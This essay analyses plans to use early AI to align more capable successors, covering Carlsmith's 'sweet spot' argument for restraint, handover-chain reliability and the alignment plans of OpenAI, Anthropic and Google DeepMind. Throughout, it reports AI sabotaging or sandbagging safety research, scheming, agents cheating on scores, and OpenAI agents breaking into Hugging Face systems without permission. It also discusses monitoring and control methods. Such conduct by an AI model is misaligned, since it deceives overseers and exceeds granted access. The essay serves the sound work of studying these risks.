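Countermeasures require investment, staying in the sweet spot requires restraint, and the fourth step works only if companies and governments devote enough resources to it. The last step, as worded, openly leaves much of the strategy undecided. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations*, Chris Leong proposed the term "endgame" for a situation in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or just long enough for people to plan the future carefully. The sweet spot is not an endgame, because AI there is close to being able to take over and could drive rapid progress in capabilities if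 somebody set it to work on them.

Carlsmith calls the stage beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to. He expects anyone who builds superintelligent agents to enter this zone eventually, unless limits on the agents' options somehow keep working at every level of capability. People could still use AI for safety there, but only after enough progress on shaping its motivations. So the most valuable thing to know by the end of the sweet spot is how to make an AI choose well when it could take over.

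### When to use a limited amount of restraint

If the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith sees a case for saving it for the sweet spot, because AI could do less of the safety work during an earlier pause, and a later one would have people working with systems that could already take over.

Suppose a coalition has enough political support to pause for twelve months in total, and that AI makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive now but would make them ten times as productive in the sweet spot. Pausing now would yield 18 months' worth of unaided work from each researcher, while pausing in the sweet spot would yield 120 months' worth.

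Carlsmith then questions whether the budget is fixed. Early restraint gives governments practice at building coalitions, gets inspection systems started, and changes which policies people regard as realistic. Using the same invented numbers, the two plans would produce equal amounts of safety work if a three-month pause now helped the coalition hold the later pause for a little over eleven and a half months, instead of the nine left in the budget. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on the assumption that pausing now leaves less time to pause later.

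Carlsmith thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race to the brink and stop at the last moment, partly because the race builds momentum. Governments might also lose the ability to stop it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from a workshop on technical AI governance, examines which events and changes in AI development would make restraint harder for governments that later wanted it. Carlsmith finds no conclusive argument for concentrating on the sweet spot and offers it as a possibility to bear in mind.

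In March 2026, Carlsmith shifted his emphasis and warned against thinking of restraint mainly as a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress and after which the race resumes as before. He prefers something like a responsible scaling policy, under which a developer must meet safety standards before it moves to a more capable system. Restraint would continue at each new level of capability, because nobody would assume that the problem had been solved, and there would have to be a procedure for approving the next stage. He wants the world to start "building the brakes" now, so that it can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

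This staged approach would leave more in place than a single pause if restraint collapsed, because developers would keep the safety methods they had needed to find for each stage they had passed. Its weakness is that the standards can change. Carlsmith says it may make sense to adjust them if unapproved projects are catching up, so approved developers could face the laxest standards when competition is fiercest. He defends this flexibility by arguing that waiting has its own risks, so requiring formal proof or near-universal agreement before each step could do harm.

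Carlsmith works at Anthropic and says he speaks only for himself. An AI company would presumably rather have an arrangement that keeps approving further development than an open-ended ban, but his argument has to be judged on its merits.

### How it differs from nearby proposals

Carlsmith's approach most closely resembles d/acc, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation. Both men want to direct progress towards protective uses. Carlsmith says that Buterin is interested in technology in general and a wide range of problems, including Covid and authoritarianism, while he himself focuses on AI labour that helps with the alignment problem. This narrower focus makes it easier to see how a feedback loop could start, since better alignment gives people safe access to better AI, which they can use for further alignment work.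 The two approaches differ less if one also counts human labour and general improvements to society.

Carlsmith is more critical of the idea of a "pivotal act", a single action that an AI is built to perform and that drastically improves the situation. People who discuss pivotal acts often assume that catastrophe is the default. The idea also leads them to look for one dramatic action, when many developers, governments and AI systems could achieve the same improvement through a large number of modest steps. He takes this second point from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and calls the alternative a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

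Carlsmith disagrees most deeply with people who think that AI labour will be too unhelpful or too unsafe to use until human researchers have made radical progress on alignment. He quotes Leahy and colleagues, who call using AI to align AI an "ordering error", because using the AI safely would require alignment first. MIRI's leaders go further and doubt that human researchers can make enough progress without first enhancing their own intelligence.

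Carlsmith replies that giving up on AI labour now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, though he admits it is also the most dangerous. He would consider giving it up only after a very serious attempt to make AI labour work, and he places a heavy burden of proof on plans that rely entirely on restraint or human research. The main question is whether there is a sweet spot where an AI can do good alignment research but is not yet capable of taking over. Anyone who believes there isn't has little reason to accept his plan, even if the world could pause indefinitely.

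### Which applications to speed up

Carlsmith says relatively little about how to make the useful applications arrive early, which is the focus of Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Carlsmith thanks Cotton-Barratt for discussing parts of the framework with him, so the paper is not wholly independent support for his view.

They recommend three groups of applications. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people see problems coming. Coordination tools would help them agree on what to do, for example by finding terms that all sides prefer to racing, or by inspecting a rival's facilities without leaking its secrets. The third group targets particular risks and includes automated safety research, information security and screening for dangerous pathogens.

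Markets will produce many of these tools anyway. Under Forethought's proposal, obviously profitable applications might arrive only weeks or months sooner, and those with weaker commercial incentives many months or even years sooner. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it addresses.

Forethought suggests several ways to gain that time. People can collect training examples of good work in a field, including rough notes and intermediate steps as well as finished papers. They can create benchmarks for developers to optimise against, and build software that helps an existing model do a particular job better. They can persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for the most important applications. Sometimes a better interface, or an institution that is ready to adopt the tool, will help more than improving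 the AI.

A group can usually do these things without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a harmful application more often requires agreement. This advantage over a pause helps explain why Forethought recommends that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk make this their focus now, and thinks that more than half could reasonably do so later. Both figures are judgements, not calculations.

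Some of the tools could backfire. A small group might use coordination tools to seize and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could help rivals enforce a terrible agreement as well as a good one. They could also start a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in important choices before humanity is wise enough to make them.

### What could go wrong

Carlsmith has three fundamental worries about using AI for safety. People may be unable to evaluate the AI's work well enough to get good work out of it. Power-seeking AI may sabotage safety research to keep it from succeeding, while doing other work well. And AI capable enough to help may already be able to disempower humanity, so it would need to be substantially aligned before people could safely ask for its help.

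These problems can make each other worse, since poor evaluation makes sabotage easier. Selective sabotage would be particularly hard to notice. If an AI wrote excellent code but produced subtly misleading safety research, the company using it might trust the research because the code was good.

Carlsmith also has three practical worries. The first is that AI may learn to automate capabilities research long before it can do the necessary safety work. Forethought's proposal partly addresses this, since people may be able to influence which comes first, but capabilities research still has an advantage because more of its tasks have clear scores. The second is that too little time may be left once AI can help. The third is that companies and governments may invest too little in safety work, and the small share of computing power that Anthropic gives to safety research suggests this worry is realistic.

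In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that the idea could give companies an excuse for dangerous development, make people complacent, or draw attention away from restraint. Safety work might speed up AI capabilities as a side effect. Even a well-behaved AI could leave people more dependent on it and less able to understand what is happening.

John found this part of Carlsmith's essay the least convincing because it seemed to classify the objections people currently raise instead of the ways future AI might fail. Carlsmith agreed that the essay risked being too anchored on the existing debate, and asked what it had left out.

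Another reader imagined AI producing a theory of how AI minds work, with a subtle mistake, deliberate or not, that leads to a loss of control. The reader did not know whether people could detect the mistake. But it seemed hard to construct a compact theory that made many correct predictions and still hid such a mistake, so experiments might expose it.

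## The argument for using early AI to align its successors

The bridge is a plan in which people use early trustworthy AI to align a somewhat more capable system, use that system to align the next one, and continue until they have an aligned superintelligence. Every step depends on AI-written safety research, so this is the kind of plan that a subtle mistake in such research would harm most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on some version of the bridge, while MIRI rejects it.

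The argument for it has five premises:

1. AI able to do good alignment research arrives before AI able to take over.
2. People can trust this AI, or can check its work.
3. Its work goes into safety fast enough to match the growth in capabilities.
4. Each generation can align the next without errors building up.
5. The chain ends in a superintelligence that keeps the world safe.

Slower capabilities research would help with the questions of time, which are the order in which abilities arrive and the pace of safety work. The questions of security are whether people can rely on the research, whether errors build up, and what the final system does for the world, and extra time helps with these only if people learn something during it.

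All five premises have to hold, so someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. A false premise doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. If researchers find they can't align the next system, they can decide not to build it, as long as their competitors do the same. It is much worse if they fail to align it but believe they have succeeded.

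### Whether AI can do the research in time

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith borrows the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) from the alignment researcher Jan Leike to describe AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided should think they could build an alignment MVP, which could then help with the remaining work. People may also be able to build only the alignment MVP unaided, in which case building it first is the approach that works.

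Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. A rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, to make sure the systems it built served its own goals. So for at least some time before a loss of control, somebody would probably have had AI capable enough to help with alignment research.

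This is a good argument about the order, but it doesn't establish the length of the period, which could be two years or two weeks. Using early AI to align its successors requires a period long enough for a lot of research. The argument also concerns only what the AI could do, and people might not manage to get that work out of it.

So far, AI has learned the engineering side of research well before the judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days,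 $3,000 of model use and further credits for running experiments. The two papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They scored one paper two out of six and the other one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments with hardly any help. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats but kept the design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

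In a further run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but neither paper was close enough to acceptance for this to matter much. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

OpenAI's experience with its own agents is similar. In September, it reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. Its agents have improved since, but in October *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, found that people still played a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas.

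These weaknesses may count less against the premise than they seem to. An AI that drops good ideas and misjudges how much time it has would also be bad at taking over the world, so slow progress in judgement may delay both the danger and the help. Using early AI to align its successors is less likely to work if taking over requires less judgement than alignment research does. July's attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could break into a real company while other agents were failing tests like this one.

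### Research that people can check and research that they must judge

People can evaluate a piece of research by examining the work itself or by examining how it was produced. In Carlsmith's example, a physicist can check a string theory textbook for errors, while someone who can't follow the physics can ask about the professors who wrote it and the people who reviewed it. With AI, examining the process means studying how a system behaves on tasks people can check, and perhaps examining its internal workings, to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't.

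How well people can check the work itself depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith uses "number-go-up" for work that aims to improve a measured score, which includes much capabilities research. In what he calls normal science, people check whether an experiment was sound, a hypothesis fits the data, or the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have no experiment or proof to settle a question, so they can only think about it and argue.

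Much alignment research is normal science. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. He is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of work, because people have a good record of evaluating science, and experiments on AI models are fast and give researchers unusually good access to what they are studying. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out how AI might become dangerous, devising methods that nobody can test yet, and deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe enough to use. People have a much weaker record of evaluating this kind of work, and experts often disagree about it for decades.

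Carlsmith would first automate the research that can be checked, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers catch them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. He denies that this plan is circular, since people can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves.

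The best evidence that AI can already do checkable alignment research comes from an experiment on ten known failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with prompts designed to defeat safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour, and get a score based on several benchmarks. Methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions were rejected. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also did better than the original on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size.

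For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours, supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 per cent.

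Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck may have inflated it. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

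That limit matters because somebody had already defined each failure and worked out how to score it. The same is true of an earlier agent, which *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used to reduce measured safety failures with little human help. These experiments turn alignment into the task of improving a score, which AI is good at.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could mislead people disastrously even if no AI tried to sabotage it. Before a developer uses a new system, somebody has to estimate how likely it is to be secretly pursuing its own goal. Deploying the system to find out would be unsafe, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much it reveals. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. If developers train AI to win human approval, the remaining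 mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

Even correct studies can add up to a false conclusion. If a misaligned system has a one-in-three chance of passing each of ten independent studies, its chance of passing all ten is about one in 59,000. But if all ten rest on one assumption, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this assumption is false in a way that lets the system pass every study, its chance of passing all ten is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because the AI agents share training data and methods and may be copies of one another.

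Carlsmith accepts that the safety case for even the first alignment MVP is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can handle that part without a major conceptual advance. So he disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much difficult judgement remains once the experiments are done. The experiment on ten failures can't settle this, because it used problems that required little judgement.

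Deliberate sabotage would make all of this harder, and an AI that secretly wanted power might also hold back its best work. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first systems able to do the research won't behave like this, especially if they resemble current models and work on limited, short-term tasks. But some people he has talked to expect any AI capable of serious science to scheme by default. If that seems likely, he thinks people should first look for a different plan, such as restraint.

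Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which is far less serious than scheming. But they caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Separately, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which is a concern for any plan to use thousands of agents.

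### Keeping up with capabilities

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can speed up alignment research as it speeds up the development of new models. There are some reasons for hope. The agents in the experiment on ten failures cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop AI from cheating or flattering its users, and these faults can slow capabilities research too.

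But mistakes in capabilities research are easier to recover from. If an AI's bad advice ruins a training run, the company can try again, whereas a bad safety case might lead to a catastrophe. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work for AI to learn from. OpenAI says that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

Chen and colleagues expect their kind of research to slow down. Their agents could try many ideas because each test took half an hour on a single chip. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days, and studying those will require much longer experiments. Alignment would continue to progress, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities.

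A small difference in the need for human judgement can matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human judgement takes up 20 per cent of the work in alignment research but only 5 per cent in capabilities research, and that AI makes everything else ten times as fast. Alignment research then becomes about 3.6 times as fast and capabilities research about 6.9 times as fast. Better AI would widen the gap. If AI did its share instantly, alignment research would be five times as fast and capabilities research twenty times as fast.

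A developer could close the gap in the first case by running capabilities research at about half its possible speed. Carlsmith therefore says that automating alignment research reduces the need for capability restraint but doesn't eliminate it.

### Ten handovers in a row

Bowkis and colleagues describe the bridge as a sequence of numbered agents. Agent 0 helps people show that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Agent 0 must not be scheming, or the chain starts from a false assurance. The hope is that each agent will be able to help align the next if the next is only a little more capable. After each handover, people must still be able to assess the new agent's research, because they will need that research for the next handover.

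If each handover succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, then n handovers in a row all succeed with probability rⁿ. Ten handovers at 98 per cent reliability each give

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

or an 82 per cent chance that the whole chain holds. Twenty give 67 per cent. For ten handovers to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each has to be about 99.9 per cent reliable. A chain that never ended would eventually fail at any fixed reliability below 100 per cent, for the same reason that a constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe.

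Handovers may become more or less reliable over time. If the first has a 2 per cent chance of failure and each later one has half the chance of the one before, all ten succeed about 96 per cent of the time. This could happen if better AI researchers found flaws that their predecessors had missed. People could also keep supervising the work, since Carlsmith's alignment MVP doesn't require them to hand over responsibility. But if the chance of failure grows by a quarter with each handover, because every new system is harder to understand, all ten succeed only about half the time.

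The handovers are also not fully independent, because successive models from one company share data, training methods and probably blind spots. In the extreme case where all ten succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would be 98 per cent instead of 82. But the similarity would also make a failure harder to catch, because each new system would tend to miss what the last one missed.

Chen and colleagues also ran an early study closer to a real handover. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the unfinished model to 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

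This is impressive for so little data, but it is an easy test of the premise. Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score, the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the two models scored only two points apart on a widely used capability index, at 156 and 158. Audits can also miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing had not detected misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which will help with that failure but may not help with new kinds.

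There is also evidence that repeated training can erode a model's safety while leaving its abilities intact. In self-distillation, a model is trained to respond without a cue as it would have responded with one, and the updated model is then used to train the model in the next round. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, applied this method to two open models, using 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The cue could be as innocuous as the word "Excellent". On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, one model's compliance rate rose from 31 to 97 per cent and the other's from 26 to 94 per cent. Their performance in mathematics and following instructions held up. The problem was worse in larger models.

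Each round in this experiment was one small training update, not a new generation of AI, and the models were far weaker than frontier systems. Specially selected harmless prompts caused the problem, but randomly chosen ones did not. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI researcher would corrupt its successor, only that a model can drift a long way without anybody intending it and that tests of ability may not reveal the change.

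One precaution is to compare each model with the first in the series. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves, measures drift against the first model so that a large change can't go unnoticed by building up in small steps. This comparison will probably become less useful as the systems grow more capable, because a superintelligence should differ from the first model in many ways and somebody has to decide which differences are bad. If AI makes that decision too, its errors may compound. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of such risks, warns that when an evaluator is revised using outputs it selected earlier, each round may reinforce its blind spots.

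The chain might also stop short of superintelligence because even unlimited research at the level of top human experts would not be enough to continue it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence, or find a way to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. Automated research would still have been useful if it produced convincing evidence of the danger.

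### What the last system would have to do

If every handover succeeds, somebody will have an aligned superintelligence. It should be far better than early trustworthy AI at strengthening the world's defences, and it could help align its successors. This is the best reason to think using early AI to align its successors could lead to lasting security.

However, the tests along the way cover only part of what would make the world safe. The assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe estimates whether the next agent is scheming. The ten failures in the experiments include problems with honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation. A system could do well on all of these tests and still serve an oppressive government, or belong to a careful company whose rival takes fewer precautions.

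An aligned superintelligence could reduce the danger from rivals in three ways. It could make alignment so cheap and easy that every developer adopted it, though this wouldn't stop people who wanted to do harm. It could help governments prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, or strengthen the world's defences until such AI couldn't overcome them. The last two are the aims of a durable pause and a defensive equilibrium, pursued with the help of a much more powerful AI. So unless safe methods spread to everyone who can build superintelligence, the bridge eventually needs one of those two strategies to succeed, and its advocates have to explain why that would be easier after superintelligence than before it.

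## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say in their alignment plans

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written a good deal about how early AI could help with alignment, but much less about how an aligned superintelligence would then keep the world safe. They disagree about how much of the research AI should take over. They mostly say that whether they would stop AI development depends on what other companies and governments do.

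Some of these documents state company policy, and others give the opinions of the people who signed them. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), signed in June by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, sets out the company's official plan. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) is a longer essay from September that Pachocki signed alone. He writes much of it in the first person, so it is better evidence of what he thinks than of what OpenAI has decided, although he makes some promises on the company's behalf.

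Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a company statement. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is also written on behalf of the company, as "we", and Scientific American dates it to 4 June 2026. *The Checklist* (2024) is a first-person essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic. He offered it as his own best guess and warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is also a first-person essay, though its ideas had already motivated major parts of the company's safety research.

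*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's overall approach to the safety and security of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The approach is designed for AGI that at least matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call it a research agenda with many open problems.

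### What early AI is for

OpenAI's aim of having AI do alignment research predates its current plan. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety.

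OpenAI's June plan keeps the idea in a broader form. Its first goal is an automated AI researcher meant for AI research in general, with alignment as one of its uses, so it will speed up capabilities too. Altman and Pachocki think that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving the whole alignment problem.

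OpenAI has since become more cautious about removing people from the process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, OpenAI's goal in autumn 2025 was a system that could do research fully by itself by March 2028. In June, Altman and Pachocki instead described AI working "in tandem" with the company's researchers. They still believe they will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment.

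Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to do what it has been told, from value alignment, where it holds to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or somebody is trying to mislead it. He cares most about value alignment in the long run, and thinks the main difficulty is generalisation, or how an AI behaves in situations unlike those in its training.

Developers have two main methods for making an AI behave well, and he finds weaknesses in both. They can reward good behaviour while training the AI to complete tasks, but it may then behave well only in situations that resemble its training. In July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into systems they had no permission to access. Developers can also build on the good behaviour that a model learns from its initial training text. But if they then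 train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to adjust its well-meaning reasoning to favour whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. Developing this theory is the most important use of early AI in his essay. It is also the most awkward, because OpenAI would need more powerful AI to understand whether more powerful AI is safe. A somewhat better model might be enough, so the plan isn't hopelessly circular, but he does not say which model would be capable enough to help and still weak enough for people to check.

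He also argues that alignment and capabilities have tended to advance together. One of his examples is monitoring a model's chain of thought, which became possible only when OpenAI developed models that reason in words. The method works because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But further progress is now making the method less reliable, partly because the models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. The example supports his view, but it also suggests that the safety methods better AI brings may not last for many generations.

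Still, OpenAI can influence which abilities come first. Pachocki says the company could make its models better at mathematics but gives this lower priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. This would be more reassuring if he had chosen alignment research over recursive self-improvement, but he groups the two together and says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

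Anthropic's researchers have concentrated on the first handover. Bowman divides the future into three chapters. In the first, people prepare. In the second, which he calls "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI can replace a person in any remote job, including AI research, and speeds up work on capabilities and safety. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks the systems in the second chapter don't need to be perfectly aligned, because people won't trust them with the most important decisions and will probably catch bad behaviour before it causes a global catastrophe.

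*Putting up Bumpers* proposes developing such systems by trial and error, with many separate checks to catch the errors, rather than hoping for a deep theory of alignment in time. A laboratory trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, then looks for misalignment by examining the model's internal workings, testing its behaviour and trying to make it misbehave. If a check finds a problem, researchers look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. Once a model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

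How far one can trust a model that passes depends on how often training goes wrong. Let m be the share of attempts that produce a dangerously misaligned model, and e the chance that such a model evades every check. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

m × e / (m × e + 1 − m)

Suppose that only 1 per cent of misaligned models pass the checks. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If 99 per cent do, the chance is about 50 per cent. The laboratory would need about two attempts on average to get a model that passes in the first case and about fifty in the second, so a long series of failures is a reason to doubt the model that finally passes.

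The essay acknowledges this problem. With half a dozen excellent checks, a laboratory might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times without undermining them, but with only two or three, a handful of attempts could be enough to select a model that evades them. The essay also relies on the observation that thorough testing before release could plausibly have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment up to then. That was easier to believe in 2025, before Anthropic's audits missed the misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents. Laboratories have to rely on the tests they have, even if better ones might have caught that misalignment.

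The plan is only meant for AI at about the level of human experts. It aims to ensure that the first automated researchers don't work against the people who rely on them. Its assumptions are likely to start failing for systems that are much better than people at reasoning, but the hope is that by then these researchers will be helping to find new methods.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish their approach from OpenAI's by saying that automation should speed up alignment research rather than be "the primary aim". They mainly want AI to help people supervise other AI. In one version of this, called amplified oversight, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Ideally, the judge would then evaluate an answer as well as someone who understood all the model's reasons for giving it and had unlimited time to think. As a second line of defence,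 DeepMind would treat the model like an employee it doesn't trust, by restricting its access and having other AI systems monitor it.

This approach rests on assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current systems. They expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them, which should let researchers discover problems along the way. But they assume no limit on how fast progress could be in calendar time. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, people might see every warning sign but have only days or weeks to respond to each, and AI would then have to take on more of the safety research. In that case, DeepMind may end up following a plan close to OpenAI's without having intended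 to.

### Pachocki's argument from defence

Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. He expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure. He thinks somebody will train an agent to do harm, and that it may do worse things than its operator intended. He also thinks other agents will pursue their own goals and bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. AI may also help to create new weapons, such as engineered pathogens. He argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against these threats by securing infrastructure, fighting rogue agents in real time and inventing new kinds of protection.

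Some of this work doesn't require new models. Pachocki says there is a narrow window in which to tighten security with the best models now available. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, and Anthropic says patching is now the bottleneck. Finding more flaws with a smarter model would not help much unless the model could also get the repairs tested and installed.

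Pachocki's argument is more convincing about fighting rogue agents in real time. If a rival's next model will be a much better attacker, today's model may not be a good enough defender. But this assumes that rivals keep scaling. Pachocki also wants governments and laboratories to coordinate on slowing down, and if they did, attackers would improve more slowly too, which would remove much of the need for speed. His argument is therefore a much weaker reason to oppose ending a race than to avoid falling behind in one.

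Faster AI progress could even hurt defenders. Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do, and that defenders need five months to fix the flaws they find with their new model. They finish a month early. If AI progress doubles in speed for everybody and attackers stay the same distance behind in capability, attackers catch up in three months. Repairs that depend on people still take five months, so defenders finish two months late. They need a longer lead or faster repairs. A single careful laboratory might gain a longer lead by training faster, provided its rivals do not speed up in response and nobody steals the model.

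OpenAI's own models are also a source of the danger. During a test, its agents attacked Hugging Face with no outside enemy involved. Pachocki writes that the defence has to come from aligned AI, but that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Each new model is therefore a possible attacker unless its developer has good evidence otherwise.

He warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness, and calls racing forward at all costs absurd. He doesn't claim that defence will ever gain a permanent advantage. If attackers keep improving, defenders will have to as well, so better defensive AI may only buy time. It would lead to security only if the protections it produced kept working against later attackers, or if people used the time to solve alignment.

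### What end state they have in mind

OpenAI describes the future it wants mostly in terms of who has power. Altman and Pachocki hope to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and believe a world with widely distributed power is safer than one in which a few companies or governments control AI. They expect society to become resilient to the technology over time, as it did with cars by developing seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests. OpenAI takes the same gradual view in its new principles from April, asking society to deal with "each successive level of AI capability" and work out the way forward together (Euronews, *OpenAI just changed its principals*, 2026).

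This resembles a defensive equilibrium more than anything else in the three laboratories' plans. But the comparison with cars understates the difficulty, because countries could learn from millions of separate accidents over many decades, whereas a loss of control over AI might happen only once. Giving everyone powerful AI also gives it to attackers, so the future OpenAI describes is safe only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Altman and Pachocki assert that broad access leads to resilience but don't show that it would at every level of capability.

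Pachocki adds that people should remain involved as AI improves itself, and that nobody should be able to gain extreme power by operating a large computer. He wants to leave the future in humanity's hands and describes well what that would require, but he doesn't explain how people would keep a meaningful part in research that AI does much better and faster.

Anthropic's plan depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and in 2023 the company described three kinds of scenario. In an optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and Anthropic could turn to problems such as misuse and the balance of power. In an intermediate one, alignment takes a great deal of work, and Anthropic's main contribution is to find safe training methods and spread them. In a pessimistic one, nobody can control AI that is much more capable than people, so nobody should build it, and Anthropic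 would collect evidence of the danger and warn others.

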